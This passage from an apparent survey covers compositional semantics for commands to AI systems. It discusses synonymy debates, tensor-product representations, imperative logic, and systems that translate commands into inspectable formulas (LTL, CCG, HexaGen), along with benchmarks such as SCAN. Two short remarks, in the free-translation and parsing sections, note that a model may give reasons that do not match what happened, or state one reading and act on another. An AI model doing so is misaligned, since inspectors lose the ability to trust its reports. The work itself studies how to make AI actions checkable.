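The construction makes every new meaning a table. The table for s has one row that pairs s with m(s), and another row for each t that pairs μ(t) with μ(s.t). A table may have to contain itself, which ordinary set theory forbids, so Zadrozny uses a version that permits it. In the "high seas" example, the table for "high" has a row for "wall" that leads to a high wall and a row for "seas" that leads to the open sea. The rows don't have to follow any pattern. Requiring the meanings to be computable doesn't rule out such tables, because a program that can compute the old meanings can also compute the tables.

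### The replies to Zadrozny

In *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, Lappin and Zadrozny report and try to answer two objections from Kazmi and Pelletier (1998). The first is that μ replaces the original meanings with functions, and so no longer describes what the expressions mean. Lappin and Zadrozny reply that semanticists have treated meanings as functions since Montague, who did so even for names. The second objection is that we could just as well let every expression mean itself, which would also be compositional and keep the old meanings recoverable, but would explain nothing. Lappin and Zadrozny reply that an expression is not a meaning, whereas μ(s) at least delivers one.

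Westerståhl's main complaint is about how μ treats synonyms. Suppose two expressions have the same meaning, but adding the same word to each gives phrases with different meanings. This is a counterexample to compositionality, and μ removes it by giving the two expressions different tables, though nobody has offered a reason to think they differ in meaning. Lappin and Zadrozny reply that any compositional assignment would have to give the two expressions different meanings. They also prove that a version of μ gives identical tables to expressions that are interchangeable everywhere.

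Researchers still dispute whether a theory has to respect people's prior judgements of synonymy. For commands it should, because the system has to recognise that the user takes "folder" and "directory" to mean the same. Dever (1999) also took up the debate in *Compositionality as Methodology*. The Stanford Encyclopedia, citing later work by Dever, concludes that compositionality constrains a theory only when combined with assumptions about the grammar, the meanings of words and the meanings of the phrases they form.

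### Few rules that extend to new cases

A useful claim of compositionality therefore has to limit the rules it allows. Zadrozny uses two grammars for numerals to show the effect of such a limit. The first adds digits on the right, so that 427 is 42 followed by 7. If N is the value of the part on the left and D is the new digit, the value of the whole is 10N + D. If we allow only rules of the form xN + yD + z, the values of 10, 11 and 20 give x = 10, y = 1 and z = 0, so these three examples determine the value of every other numeral.

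The second grammar adds digits on the left, so that 427 is 4 followed by 27. Zadrozny proved that no polynomial gives the right values, because the 4 is worth 400 in front of 27 but only 40 in front of 7. The substitution test shows that no rule of any kind can calculate the value of the whole from the values of its parts. This grammar allows leading zeros, so "07" and "7" have the same value, but putting a 4 in front produces 407 and 47. Without leading zeros, a rule does exist, but it needs a separate case for each number of digits.

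Commands work the same way. With the words "a" and "every" and 20 nouns, the pattern "Copy a report to every folder" yields 40 × 40 = 1,600 commands. A lookup table needs 1,600 rows, while a typed grammar needs 23 word entries and a few rules. A new noun adds one entry to the grammar and 164 rows to the table. Zadrozny later suggested, in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, defining compositional semantics as the simplest semantics that obeys the principle. Pagin and Westerståhl discuss a related requirement, that the rules be easy to compute from a finite set of basic operations.

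Rules can also be systematic without being compositional in the strict sense. Lappin and Zadrozny describe theories that derive a set of possible meanings for each phrase from the sets for its parts. Such a system could return both formulas for the folder command and leave the choice between them to a later step.

### Systematicity and neural networks

Handling new combinations is also central to an old argument against neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that people who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. Systematicity is easy to explain if the mind stores sentences as structures with parts, because both sentences have the same parts and need the same operations. But in a network with one unit for each whole sentence, an engineer could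 include the unit for one of these sentences and leave out the unit for the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could be systematic, but that its architecture would not explain why. They argued that a network that did contain structures with parts would just be a way of building a symbolic system.

Both the premise and the conclusion are open to challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people who understand "within an hour" and "without a watch" may not understand "within a watch". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone can know what "natural disaster" and "wine selection" mean without knowing what "natural selection" is. According to Pagin and Westerståhl, nearly all the usual arguments for compositionality, including this one, show at most that people can compute meanings somehow.

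In a reply published in full in 1990, Paul Smolensky described a way for networks to represent structure without a separate unit for each sentence. Each item in the structure gets a list of numbers, called a filler, and each position gets another list, called a role. Multiplying each number in a filler by each number in its role produces a grid, the tensor product (⊗) of the two. The sum of these grids represents the whole structure.

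Suppose Folder 1 is (1, 2) and Folder 2 is (3, 1), while the source role is (0.6, 0.8) and the destination role is (−0.8, 0.6). "Copy Folder 1 to Folder 2" then becomes:

```
Folder 1 ⊗ source    Folder 2 ⊗ destination    Sum
 0.6   0.8            -2.4   1.8               -1.8   2.6
 1.2   1.6            -0.8   0.6                0.4   2.2
```

The reverse command, "Copy Folder 2 to Folder 1", produces a different grid, with 1 and 3 in the top row and −1 and 2 in the bottom row. Simply adding the two fillers would have given (4, 3) for both commands.

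To find the source, we multiply each row of the sum by the source role. The top row gives −1.8 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2. The result is (1, 2), which is Folder 1. We recover it exactly because the two roles are at right angles and have length 1.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin (1990) doubted that Folder 1 was a real part of the grid that could affect what the network does next, because no number in the grid belongs to Folder 1 alone. When someone writes down a formula, by contrast, its parts are also on the page, and a machine can respond to them. An inspector who knows the roles can still recover every part from the grid, but trained networks don't come with a list of roles, so researchers try to find such structure by measuring hidden states.

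Large language models can now produce and process new sentences. If they do this without composing meanings, then people's ability to understand new sentences is weaker evidence that human language is compositional. The November 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry leaves open whether the models compose meanings, because their lists of numbers are so long that the elements are hard to separate. Moisio and colleagues (2026) connect success to the variety of types in the training data. Tensor products had already shown that a network can represent structure in principle, so the open questions are which trained networks do so and under what conditions.

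### What a command denotes

So far, this section has treated a command as denoting a condition on the end state. The linguist Paul Portner proposed instead that it denotes a property that only the addressee can have, such as copying a report to every folder. If the addressee accepts the command, the property goes on the addressee's to-do list, and the addressee should act so as to fulfil the list as far as possible. The list also includes properties from earlier commands, so if the user has already said "Leave Folder 3 alone", an inspector can see that the two commands conflict.

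Magdalena Kaufmann treats commands as modal statements, meaning statements about what must or should happen. "Copy a report to every folder" is then close to "You should copy a report to every folder", with extra conditions, such as the speaker's authority, that make it an order instead of a description. Because "should" has scope as well, this allows a further reading:

∃x(report(x) ∧ should(∀y(folder(y)→copied(x,y))))

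On this reading, the user has a particular report in mind, and the system should copy it to every folder. If that report is Report 2, only one outcome is acceptable, whereas the same-report reading allows three. A condition on the end state alone can't express this difference.

The legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that the logic of statements can give odd results when applied to commands. If Ann posted the letter, then she posted it or burned it. The same inference would take us from "Post the letter" to "Post the letter or burn it", and someone given the second command could reasonably burn the letter. Some philosophers accept the inference and say the second command is only misleading, because it suggests that the addressee may choose. Others reject it because they think offering a choice is part of what "or" means in a command. On Portner's account, adding an item to the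 addressee's to-do list need not add its weaker consequences. Kaufmann's account has the same problem as Ross's example if "should" follows standard modal logic, in which "you should post it" entails "you should post it or burn it".

The folder command has the same problem. The same-report formula entails the any-report formula, so a program that checked whether the system's formula followed from the user's would accept the any-report reading even when the user wanted the same report everywhere. Of the 81 outcomes that this reading allows, 78 would be wrong. The program should instead check whether the user's formula follows from the system's, so that everything the system might do satisfies the user's command.

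### Idioms and context

Idioms fail the substitution test. "Kick the bucket" can mean "die", but "kick the pail" can't, even if "bucket" and "pail" are synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites an estimate of about 25,000 idioms in English. The usual reply is to treat "kick the bucket" as a single long word or to give it its own grammar rule. Pagin and Westerståhl note that "pull strings" is more flexible. People can add "some" before "strings" and then refer to the strings with a pronoun, as when they say that Kim's family "pulled some strings" but "they" weren't enough. A grammar can handle this by giving "pull" and "strings" special meanings that combine only with each other.

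In a command language, an inspector has to approve each idiom, such as "kill the process", as a separate entry. People also have to learn idioms individually, so a fixed list of them doesn't undermine the compositional explanation of how people understand new sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a greater threat to that explanation from patterns that people can extend, such as "cried her eyes out" and "worked her butt off".

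The effects of context are harder to list. In the same article, "the dog spoon" can mean a spoon with a picture of a dog, one that the dogs have slobbered on, or one commemorating a Year of the Dog. Similarly, the report in "Copy the Tuesday report" might be about Tuesday, due on Tuesday or written on Tuesday. One reply is that the phrase always means just a report somehow related to Tuesday, which is too vague for a system to act on. Another is that the phrase contains a hidden variable for the relation, much as "he" stands for a different person on different occasions. The second reply suits inspection better, because the system has to fill in the variable before it acts and can display the value.

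Quotation also breaks the substitution test. "Find every file that contains 'folder'" and "Find every file that contains 'directory'" describe different searches, even if the two words are synonyms. Pagin and Westerståhl solve this by letting the meaning of an expression depend on its position in the sentence, so that an expression inside quotation marks refers to itself.

Other commands depend on the wider situation, and here Pagin and Westerståhl distinguish two versions of the principle. In the stricter one, context c affects only the parts:

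m(F(a, b), c) = r(m(a, c), m(b, c))

In the weaker one, the rule can use the context as well:

m(F(a, b), c) = r(m(a, c), m(b, c), c)

The sentence "It rains" shows the difference between the two versions. Its meaning may depend on the place, even though neither "it" nor "rains" seems to refer to one. The weaker version can handle this, but an inspector then has to know what context the rule used.

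The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point with chess notation. The entry "Nb5" records a knight's move to the square b5, but if the player still has both knights, only the earlier moves show which one moved. The command "Now do the same for the invoices" also depends on what came before it. To check a system's formula for it, an inspector needs to see the previous command and how the system interpreted it.

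## Systems that write out their reading before acting

Some systems translate a command into a formula or program and then execute it, so an inspector can stop a mistake before the system acts. Developers have built them in several ways, each of which leaves a different record.

| Design | On record | Not on record |
|---|---|---|
| A grammar and lexicon derive the formula | The word entries, every rule applied and the formula | Why the system preferred this derivation, if a trained model ranked several |
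| A language model writes the formula freely | The formula | How the words of the command led to it |
| A grammar limits what the model can write | The formula and the options allowed at each step | Why the model picked one allowed option over another |
| A model answers set questions about the command, and a fixed program builds the formula from the answers | The questions, the probability of each answer and the formula | How the model arrived at each answer |
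| A typed grammar parses the model's text afterwards | The text, its derivation and its formula | How the model got from the command to the text |

### Deriving the formula with a grammar

The oldest design works like the derivations of the folder command shown earlier. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at MIT around 1970, took typed commands about simulated toy blocks. Winograd wrote its grammar and word meanings by hand, and the program used them to turn each command into a procedure for moving blocks. It also recorded its goals, so a user could ask why it had moved a block and learn, for example, that the move was made to clear the top of another block.

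Later parsers learned their word meanings from data. Yoav Artzi and Luke Zettlemoyer's 2013 parser for route instructions used combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), and it learned from instructions paired with demonstrations of the correct route. It translated "move forward twice" into a description of an action a:

λa.move(a) ∧ dir(a, forward) ∧ len(a, 2)

Each of the three conditions comes from one word. If the simulated walker takes only one step, an inspector can look up the entry for "twice" and see whether the parser learned it wrongly. The numerical weights the parser learned for choosing among derivations are harder to interpret.

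In *Towards Reliable Compositional Behavior in QALD Systems*, Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano describe NeoDUDES, a current system of this kind that turns questions into database queries. For "What is the birth name of Angela Merkel?", the entry for "birth name" has two open variables, x for the person and y for the name, and it links x to the word "of". The entry for "Angela Merkel" has a single variable that stands for her. To combine the entries, the program replaces x with Merkel's variable, merges the conditions of both entries and removes x from the list of open variables. This leaves the condition that y is Merkel's birth name. The program repeats this step up the tree of grammatical relations in the question, and a demonstration version displays the starting entries and the result.

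Many questions allow several combinations. NeoDUDES tries them one at a time, and a language model trained to compare pairs of queries chooses the final query. An inspector can follow how the chosen query was built, but not why the language model chose it. Someone must also supply a lexicon with all the relevant ways of expressing each property, and the search can take much longer than getting an answer from a language model.

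*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (Coppola, 2026) puts the language model first instead. The model settles ambiguities, such as which word a phrase like "with a telescope" belongs to, and a typed grammar then compiles the result into a formula. The grammar produced the correct formula for all 33 test sentences, though 33 sentences are little evidence of how much of English it covers. When a language model had to write out the grammatical structure directly, it attached only 12.4% of words to the right place. The model also chooses between readings before the derivation begins, so the derivation can't explain the choice.

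### Letting a language model write freely

A language model can also write a program directly, with no grammar for the English command. For the folder command, it might produce either of these:

```
# any-report reading
for folder in folders:
    copy(choose(reports), folder)

# same-report reading
report = choose(reports)
for folder in folders:
    copy(report, folder)
```

Both programs are easy to inspect. The first chooses a report inside the loop, so each folder can get a different one, while the second chooses before the loop, so every folder gets the same one.

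Python is compositional, but the translation from English into Python doesn't have to be. A model that wrote the second program may have given "a report" wide scope or reproduced a common pattern from its training data, and the program would look the same. An inspector sees the program but not a derivation that explains why the model chose it. If asked for its reasons, the model may give an account that doesn't match what happened.

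The formula is enough to decide whether this command should run. A derivation is useful after an error, when a developer wants to prevent it from happening again. If a grammar-based system misreads "every", the developer can find the faulty entry and correct it for all commands that contain the word. With free translation, the developer can reword the prompt or train the model further, but must run new tests to see which other commands the change affected.

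### The HEXAGONS experiment

In *From Abstraction to Action*, Lisha and Tsarfaty (2026) tested whether models follow instructions better when they write programs, and whether the choice of programming language matters. They used HEXAGONS, a collection of 620 drawing procedures with 4,177 instructions. The procedures come from a game in which one player describes a picture on a board of hexagonal tiles and another recreates it. The game rewarded speed as well as accuracy, so players put a lot of information into few words. "A blue flower", for example, stands for seven tiles.

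Each model received a whole procedure at once and answered in one of three ways. In the direct condition, it listed the row, column and colour of every tile to paint. In the second condition, it wrote ordinary Python code to compute that list. In the third, it wrote Python with the help of HexaGen, a domain-specific language (DSL) that Lisha and Tsarfaty designed for the task. A DSL is a small formal language whose operations match the concepts of one field, and HexaGen has 41 operations for making, copying, rotating and combining shapes. A blue flower could look like this:

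```
center = Tile(5, 4)
flower = center + Circle(center, radius=1)
flower.draw('blue')
```

`Circle` returns the ring of six tiles around the centre, and `+` joins the ring to the centre tile. A reader can see how the model interpreted "flower" and where it put the flower. In the direct condition, the same interpretation would be a list of seven coordinates.

The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of painted tiles that are correct with the share of correct tiles that the model painted. A perfect score is 1. The percentage of boards with no mistakes is in brackets.

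| Model | Direct answer | Plain Python | HexaGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 0.765 (32.2%) | 0.757 (29.6%) | 0.831 (44.1%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | 0.745 (38.2%) | 0.793 (41.9%) | 0.853 (51.1%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.556 (17.7%) | 0.587 (17.2%) | 0.663 (23.7%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.407 (12.3%) | 0.495 (14.5%) | 0.512 (14.0%) |

Lisha and Tsarfaty also ran GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro at low effort, for six settings in total. HexaGen gave the best F1 score in all six, and at high effort both models scored above the human result of 0.821. Plain Python beat direct answers in five of the six, but the share of perfect boards hardly changed overall. Writing a program therefore helped somewhat, but less than having the right operations available.

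All three methods did about equally well on instructions at HEXAGONS's lowest abstraction level, but HexaGen led by up to 0.21 at levels 2 and 3. This makes sense, because a library of shapes is little help when an instruction names individual tiles.

Two features of the experiment make these gains harder to interpret. If a program crashed, the model received the error message and could try again up to three times, but it had no retries when it answered directly. The comparison between plain Python and HexaGen is fairer, since both allowed retries. Lisha and Tsarfaty also designed HexaGen after studying training examples from the same game, so it fits these drawings unusually well.

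They found a similar but less clear-cut effect in computer-aided design, using a library of only eight operations. Another model compared pictures of the resulting objects and rated those made with the library better in seven of eight comparisons. Part of the gain came from fewer programs failing to run. On the most detailed instructions, the library cut a Qwen3 model's failure rate from 51.3% to 35.1%.

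### When models design the language

Designing a domain-specific language (DSL) takes expert time, so Lisha and Tsarfaty had models write their own for HEXAGONS. Each model started from a library that could only paint single tiles. It looked for recurring patterns in the instructions, wrote operations for them and documented the result.

HexaGen beat the best of these libraries by 0.03 to 0.10 F1, depending on the model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of the model-made libraries improved on the minimal one, which scored 0.839, compared with 0.861 for HexaGen. The results also varied a lot between attempts. With the same procedure, GPT-5.1 produced one library that scored 0.816 and another that scored 0.700, which was worse than using no library.

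The weaker library treated the hexagonal board as a rectangular grid. Seven of its ten operations relied on this mistake, and all seven painted the wrong tiles without raising an error. The procedure had removed any operation that failed its own worked examples, but the model had written those examples too, and such a check can't catch a mistaken assumption that the code and the examples share. Someone who read only a drawing program would probably also miss the mistake, because it is in the library, and a program that calls the library can look sensible.

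### Commands about time

The formulas for the folder command describe only where the files end up. Commands to robots often depend on order as well, and many researchers translate them into linear temporal logic (LTL). This logic adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not":

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □p | p is always true |
| ◇p | p is true at some point, now or later |
| ○p | p is true at the next moment |
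| p U q | q becomes true at some point, and p is true until then |

In *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning*, Argenziano, Umili and colleagues (2025) work through a command to a vineyard robot. The robot must not call a second robot for support unless it has visited line 1 of the vineyard right before, and must not visit line 1 without calling for support right after. The translation has four steps:

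1. A language model picks out the phrases that refer to something in the vineyard, such as "call the support robot" and "line 1".
2. The system replaces these phrases with letters, so that the command begins "You cannot a without visiting b right before".
3. A model trained on such sentences writes the formula □(b ↔ ○a). It requires b to be true at any moment exactly when a is true at the next.
4. The system matches each phrase to the closest description in a list of things the robot can do or detect. The result is □(robot_at_loc_l1 ↔ ○call_support).

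A planning program then searches for actions that satisfy the formula. Each step produces readable output, so an inspector can tell whether an error came from the choice of phrases, the logic or the matching. But step 3 is a free translation, so there is no derivation showing how its output follows from its input.

The final formula differs from the command in two ways. Nothing comes before the first moment, so the formula allows the robot to call for support immediately, without having visited line 1. The formula also requires the robot to call three times if it stays at line 1 for three moments.

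LTL also has no variables for objects such as reports and folders, so a translator has to spell out every combination. With two reports and two folders, let c₁₂ mean that Report 1 is in Folder 2, and so on. The two readings of the folder command are then:

Any report: ◇((c₁₁ ∨ c₂₁) ∧ (c₁₂ ∨ c₂₂))

Same report: ◇((c₁₁ ∧ c₁₂) ∨ (c₂₁ ∧ c₂₂))

The difference in scope is still there, but it is harder to spot without ∀ and ∃, and the formulas get longer with every new file.

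### Matching words to the world

Many translators score almost perfectly on LTL benchmarks, but *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) argues that these scores cover only part of the task. Its benchmark, VLTL-Bench, scores four stages separately. Lifting replaces phrases with placeholders, as in steps 1 and 2 above. Translation produces a formula with those placeholders, and grounding matches them to actions and objects in a particular setting. Verification checks the finished formula against sample sequences of events.

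The benchmark covers a warehouse, a set of traffic lights and a search-and-rescue mission. In the warehouse, for example, "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" should become `search(wine_glass)`. The researchers created the benchmark's sentences by filling 43 templates with varied descriptions of actions and objects.

A translator called NL2TL produced the right formula every time in all three settings when it received sentences with the correct placeholders. Over the whole process, its accuracy fell to 54.4% for search and rescue, 60.1% for traffic lights and 46.2% for the warehouse. Most of the loss came from grounding, where an error can send the robot to fetch the wrong object even if the formula's logical structure is right. In the warehouse, the best combination of model and prompt matched 34.4% of phrases correctly, and got every phrase in a sentence right only 13.0% of the time.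 The grounding tests used GPT-4.1-mini and two older models, so current models may do better.

### Limiting the output to a grammar

A language model translating a sentence into temporal logic normally chooses each piece of the formula from its whole vocabulary, including pieces that would make the formula ungrammatical. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) presents GraFT, a system that prevents ungrammatical choices. A small model first labels which words belong to which placeholder, and a second model then writes the formula. Before each choice, a program works out which pieces the grammar of temporal logic allows next and gives all others a probability of zero. This leaves between 1 and 20 options instead of 32,182.

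Suppose the model gives the correct piece a probability of 0.5, another grammatical piece 0.3 and ungrammatical pieces 0.2 in total. Removing the ungrammatical pieces raises the correct piece's probability to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the model had given 0.5 to the wrong grammatical piece and 0.3 to the correct one, the wrong one would rise to 0.625 instead. Removing ungrammatical pieces never changes the ranking of the grammatical ones, so it can't by itself correct a misreading.

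GraFT also applies the restriction during training, so the model doesn't have to learn to avoid impossible pieces. This seems to help most when examples are scarce. With 500 training examples, GraFT translated 97.7%, 91.5% and 85.0% of commands correctly on three older benchmarks. One version of NL2TL reached 93.0%, 83.8% and 80.4%, and another reached 91.5%, 82.6% and 83.7%. With 2,000 examples, GraFT scored above 99% on all three. But these benchmarks contain only 39, 188 and 142 different formulas, so most of them can appear in the training data.

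GraFT was much less accurate when the researchers trained it on two benchmarks and tested it on the third. Its accuracy was 63.2%, 41.1% or 21.2%, depending on which benchmark they left out. GraFT can only produce grammatical formulas, so in the worst case it turned nearly four out of five commands into formulas that were grammatical but wrong.

Because of the restriction, a program can record which rules of the temporal logic grammar produced each part of the formula. This derivation shows why the formula is well formed, but it doesn't connect any symbol to a word in the command.

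### Building a formula from answers

In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) do without text generation altogether. Their translator uses a classifier, a model that reads a command and a question and gives a probability for each permitted answer. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", four questions are enough:

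- Does the command ask for a visit? Yes.
- Which place should the robot visit? street_5.
- Does it rule out a place? Yes.
- Which place must the robot avoid? parking_lot_2.

A fixed program turns these answers into ◇street_5 ∧ □¬parking_lot_2. The answers are a more useful record than GraFT's list of permitted pieces because each one is about the content of the command. If the robot avoids the wrong place, the inspector can find the question that the model answered wrongly and see the probability it assigned to each option, but can't see how the network arrived at that answer.

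A fixed list of questions can't cover every way of nesting conditions, so Schön and colleagues also built a version that fills in the formula from the outside in. Suppose that each time the robot is at street 5, it must then keep away from parking lot 2 until it gets to house 4. The formula for this command should be:

□(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4))

The model first generates □, then →, then street_5 and U together, then ¬ and house_4, and finally parking_lot_2. At each stage, its input is the formula so far and the whole command. A mistake at an early stage affects everything below it.

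Both versions produce only well-formed formulas, but the list of questions limits which formulas they can produce. For one robot, the questions covered 674 of 678 reference formulas. One of the four exceptions was a rule never to pick up bottle 2 at house 4, which the system can't express, though it will still output a formula. If the model finds none of the listed patterns in a command, the output is ⊤, which is true whatever the robot does.

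Schön and colleagues compared their translators with small language models they had trained on the same data, and with two large models that received rules and examples in the prompt. They counted a formula as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference.

| Test | Question-based translator | Best small language model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot commands with many possible places and objects | 80.0% | 80.1% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
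| Formulas with structures absent from training | 66.3% | 52.2% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Commands to a mine rover | 95.4% | 83.6% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

The large models were the most accurate on all three tests, even though nothing guarantees that their formulas are well formed. The question-based translator's advantage is that it can run on the robot itself. On a laptop, it took about 0.06 seconds per command in the first and third tests. Schön and colleagues defined which kinds of command the rover accepts, so their questions covered all of them, which also helped the rover result.

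### Parsing the model's text afterwards

In *From Dependency to Compositionality*, Pareschi (2026) lets the language model write ordinary sentences and then parses them with CCG. This process, which Pareschi also calls lifting, produces a formula in which every part comes from a word entry or a rule for combining phrases. It needs no access to the model's internal states.

To test whether existing tools can do this, Pareschi collected 2,922 sentences from four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The parser found a derivation for every sentence, and 97.7% received a well-formed formula. An older set of meaning rules produced well-formed formulas for only 40.3%, mostly because it mishandled commas, hyphens and possessives. Pareschi didn't check whether the parser had analysed the sentences correctly. The collection contained only statements, so it is unclear how well the method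 would work on commands.

Because CCG can derive the same reading in several ways, Pareschi also checked whether the order of the steps affected the result. A program rewrote the derivations to combine words in an order closer to left to right. Of 2,814 pairs of derivations, 2,790 gave identical formulas, and the other 24 were malformed in both versions. An inspector can therefore expect the same formula whichever of these equivalent derivations the parser finds.

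A program that works from left to right can also check some claims before the sentence is finished. In these sentences, 74% of the properties that the grammar assembled from several words were complete before the last word. Of the relations between things, 55% were complete by then with the parser's usual derivations and 67% with the rewritten ones. In "I will copy Report 1 to Folder 2", the destination comes last, so a checker would have to wait for the end.

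Pareschi suggests checking only the claims that appear in all of the parser's best analyses, or weighting a single analysis by the parser's confidence in it. Under the first approach, if an agent announces "I will copy a report to every folder", the parser should return two formulas. Both imply that every folder will contain a report, so a program could check that claim, but it would have to ask the agent whether every folder will get the same report.

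The derivation here starts from the agent's sentence, so it does not show how the agent got from the user's command to that sentence. Free translation has the same gap. An agent that writes a sentence for the parser and then calls its file tools separately could also state one reading and act on another.

### Errors that checkers catch and readings they accept

A parser, compiler or type checker can test a formula before the system acts on it, whichever design produced the formula. In *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees*, Chen, Nie and colleagues (2025) describe a small language for robots, with commands such as `forward 2;` and `grasp bottle;`, and a compiler that reports misspelled commands, missing semicolons and arguments of the wrong kind. When the compiler finds an error, the language model receives the message and tries again.

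GPT-4o wrote programs for 25 tasks. With examples in the prompt, 24 programs compiled and 21 did what the task required. Without examples, 12 compiled on the first attempt. After GPT-4o received the error messages, 23 compiled, but only 17 did what the task required. The "correctness guarantees" in the title therefore apply only to the form of the program. For a task such as "Go forward a little", the compiler would accept any positive number.

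The table contrasts errors that automatic checks catch with wrong readings that they accept.

| Checker | Rejects | Accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Parser for temporal logic | "street_5 ∧", which is incomplete | ◇street_5 ∧ ◇house_4 for "Visit street 5, then house 4", although it allows either order |
| Compiler for the robot language | `goto 1;`, which lacks a second coordinate | `forward 3;` for "Move forward 5 meters" |
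| Type checker that separates items from locations | `deliver(loading_dock, bench)` | `deliver(chair, loading_dock)` when the user meant the bench |
| Python interpreter | A call to an operation that doesn't exist | An operation that paints the wrong hexagonal tiles |

Even published translations can leave out part of an instruction. The GraFT paper introduces its task by translating "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" as ◇(red_room ∧ ◇green_room). The formula has no term for the box. If its two propositions describe the robot's position, a robot satisfies the formula by walking through the red room and then the green room without moving the box.

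Catching these errors requires information about what the user wants. VLTL-Bench supplies some by including two sample sequences of events for each command, one that should satisfy the formula and one that should violate it. For the folder command, a user could look at an outcome with Report 1 in two folders and Report 2 in the other two. If the user rejects this outcome, the any-report formula must be wrong, because it accepts it.

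However, checking formulas on only two sample sequences misses many wrong ones. In the warehouse, 46.2% of NL2TL's formulas gave the right result on both sequences, but no model that English and colleagues tested there matched all of a sentence's phrases correctly more than 13.0% of the time. Some of the formulas that passed probably referred to the wrong actions or objects.

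## Experiments that train on some combinations and test on others

A language model that translates commands freely leaves no derivation to inspect, so researchers have to test its behaviour to find out whether it builds its readings from parts. Suppose a system has learned from examples such as "Copy a report to Folder 2" and "Copy Report 1 to every folder". If it learned what "a report" and "every folder" each contribute, it should also handle "Copy a report to every folder", even if it has never seen the two phrases together.

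Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. To measure it, researchers usually write a small artificial language with rules that give the correct output for every command. They leave chosen combinations out of the training set, check that each part of those combinations still appears in it, and test the system only on the combinations they left out. Because they control the training set, they know exactly what evidence the system had. A high score shows that the system could generalise from that evidence to the new combinations, and a low score shows that this kind of system needs more data or a different way of learning.

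### SCAN, a language of movement commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a language with 13 words. Each command translates into a sequence made up of six possible actions. For example, "look opposite left twice" takes three steps:

1. "Look" becomes LOOK.
2. "Opposite left" puts two left turns in front of the action, which gives LTURN LTURN LOOK.
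3. "Twice" repeats the whole sequence, which gives LTURN LTURN LOOK LTURN LTURN LOOK.

The other rules are just as simple. "Look left" means to turn left once and then look, and "look around left" means to do that four times. "Walk and run" means WALK RUN, while "walk after run" means RUN WALK.

These few rules produce 20,910 commands. There are 34 basic phrases, such as "walk", "turn left" and "jump around right". Each can stand alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. Joining any two of these with "and" or "after" adds 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,808 commands to those 102.

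SCAN has no ambiguous commands. In ordinary English, "walk and jump twice" could mean doing both twice, but SCAN's grammar always applies "twice" to the jump alone. So we couldn't predict from even a perfect SCAN score which reading of the folder command a system would choose.

### The "jump" and length tests

For each test, Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants of the recurrent network, an older design that reads a command one word at a time. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best variant got 99.8% of the rest right. One network still scored about 93% after training on only 4%. But a random split rarely tests anything very new. Even a training set with 2% of the commands included every phrase without "and" or "after" that appeared in the test, so the network only had to join phrases it had already seen.

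In a harder test, the networks trained on "jump" by itself and on all the commands that used only other verbs. They then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". The best variant got 1.2% right. The training set had contained "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", which is enough for a person to work out what "twice" means.

The same experiment with "turn left" went much better, with a best score of 90.3%. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the training outputs, where LTURN also occurred in the output for "walk left" and many other commands, while JUMP occurred only in the output for "jump". Adding 8 longer commands containing "jump" to the training set raised accuracy to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

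Even the successful networks made strange mistakes. One that did well on "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A developer who had checked only the longer command would have had no reason to expect the shorter one to fail.

In the length test, the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8%, partly because the networks stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the output to have the correct length, the score rose to 60.2%. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) identifies another difficulty. "Walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions, so the training set contains no commands of this form, but about 80% of the test commands include one. The test therefore measures how well networks handle new combinations as well as longer outputs.

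*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that very simple models can do well on SCAN without generalising compositionally. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up study in which Loula, Baroni and Lake criticised the original SCAN tests and instead used new commands made from familiar words, such as "jump around right". They found considerably more evidence of systematic behaviour, but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

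### Measuring how new the combinations are

Each SCAN test leaves out one pattern that the researchers picked by hand. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, developed a way to measure how much a training set and a test set differ in all their combinations at once. They call the single parts atoms and the combinations compounds. For example, the training questions might be "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Both sets contain the same atoms equally often but combine them differently.

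They calculate the difference between the two sets, or divergence, as

D = 1 − Σ pᵅ q¹⁻ᵅ

where p is an item's share of the training set, q is its share of the test set, and the sum covers all items. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, which rewards similar shares. For compounds, α is 0.1, which makes it matter more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often.

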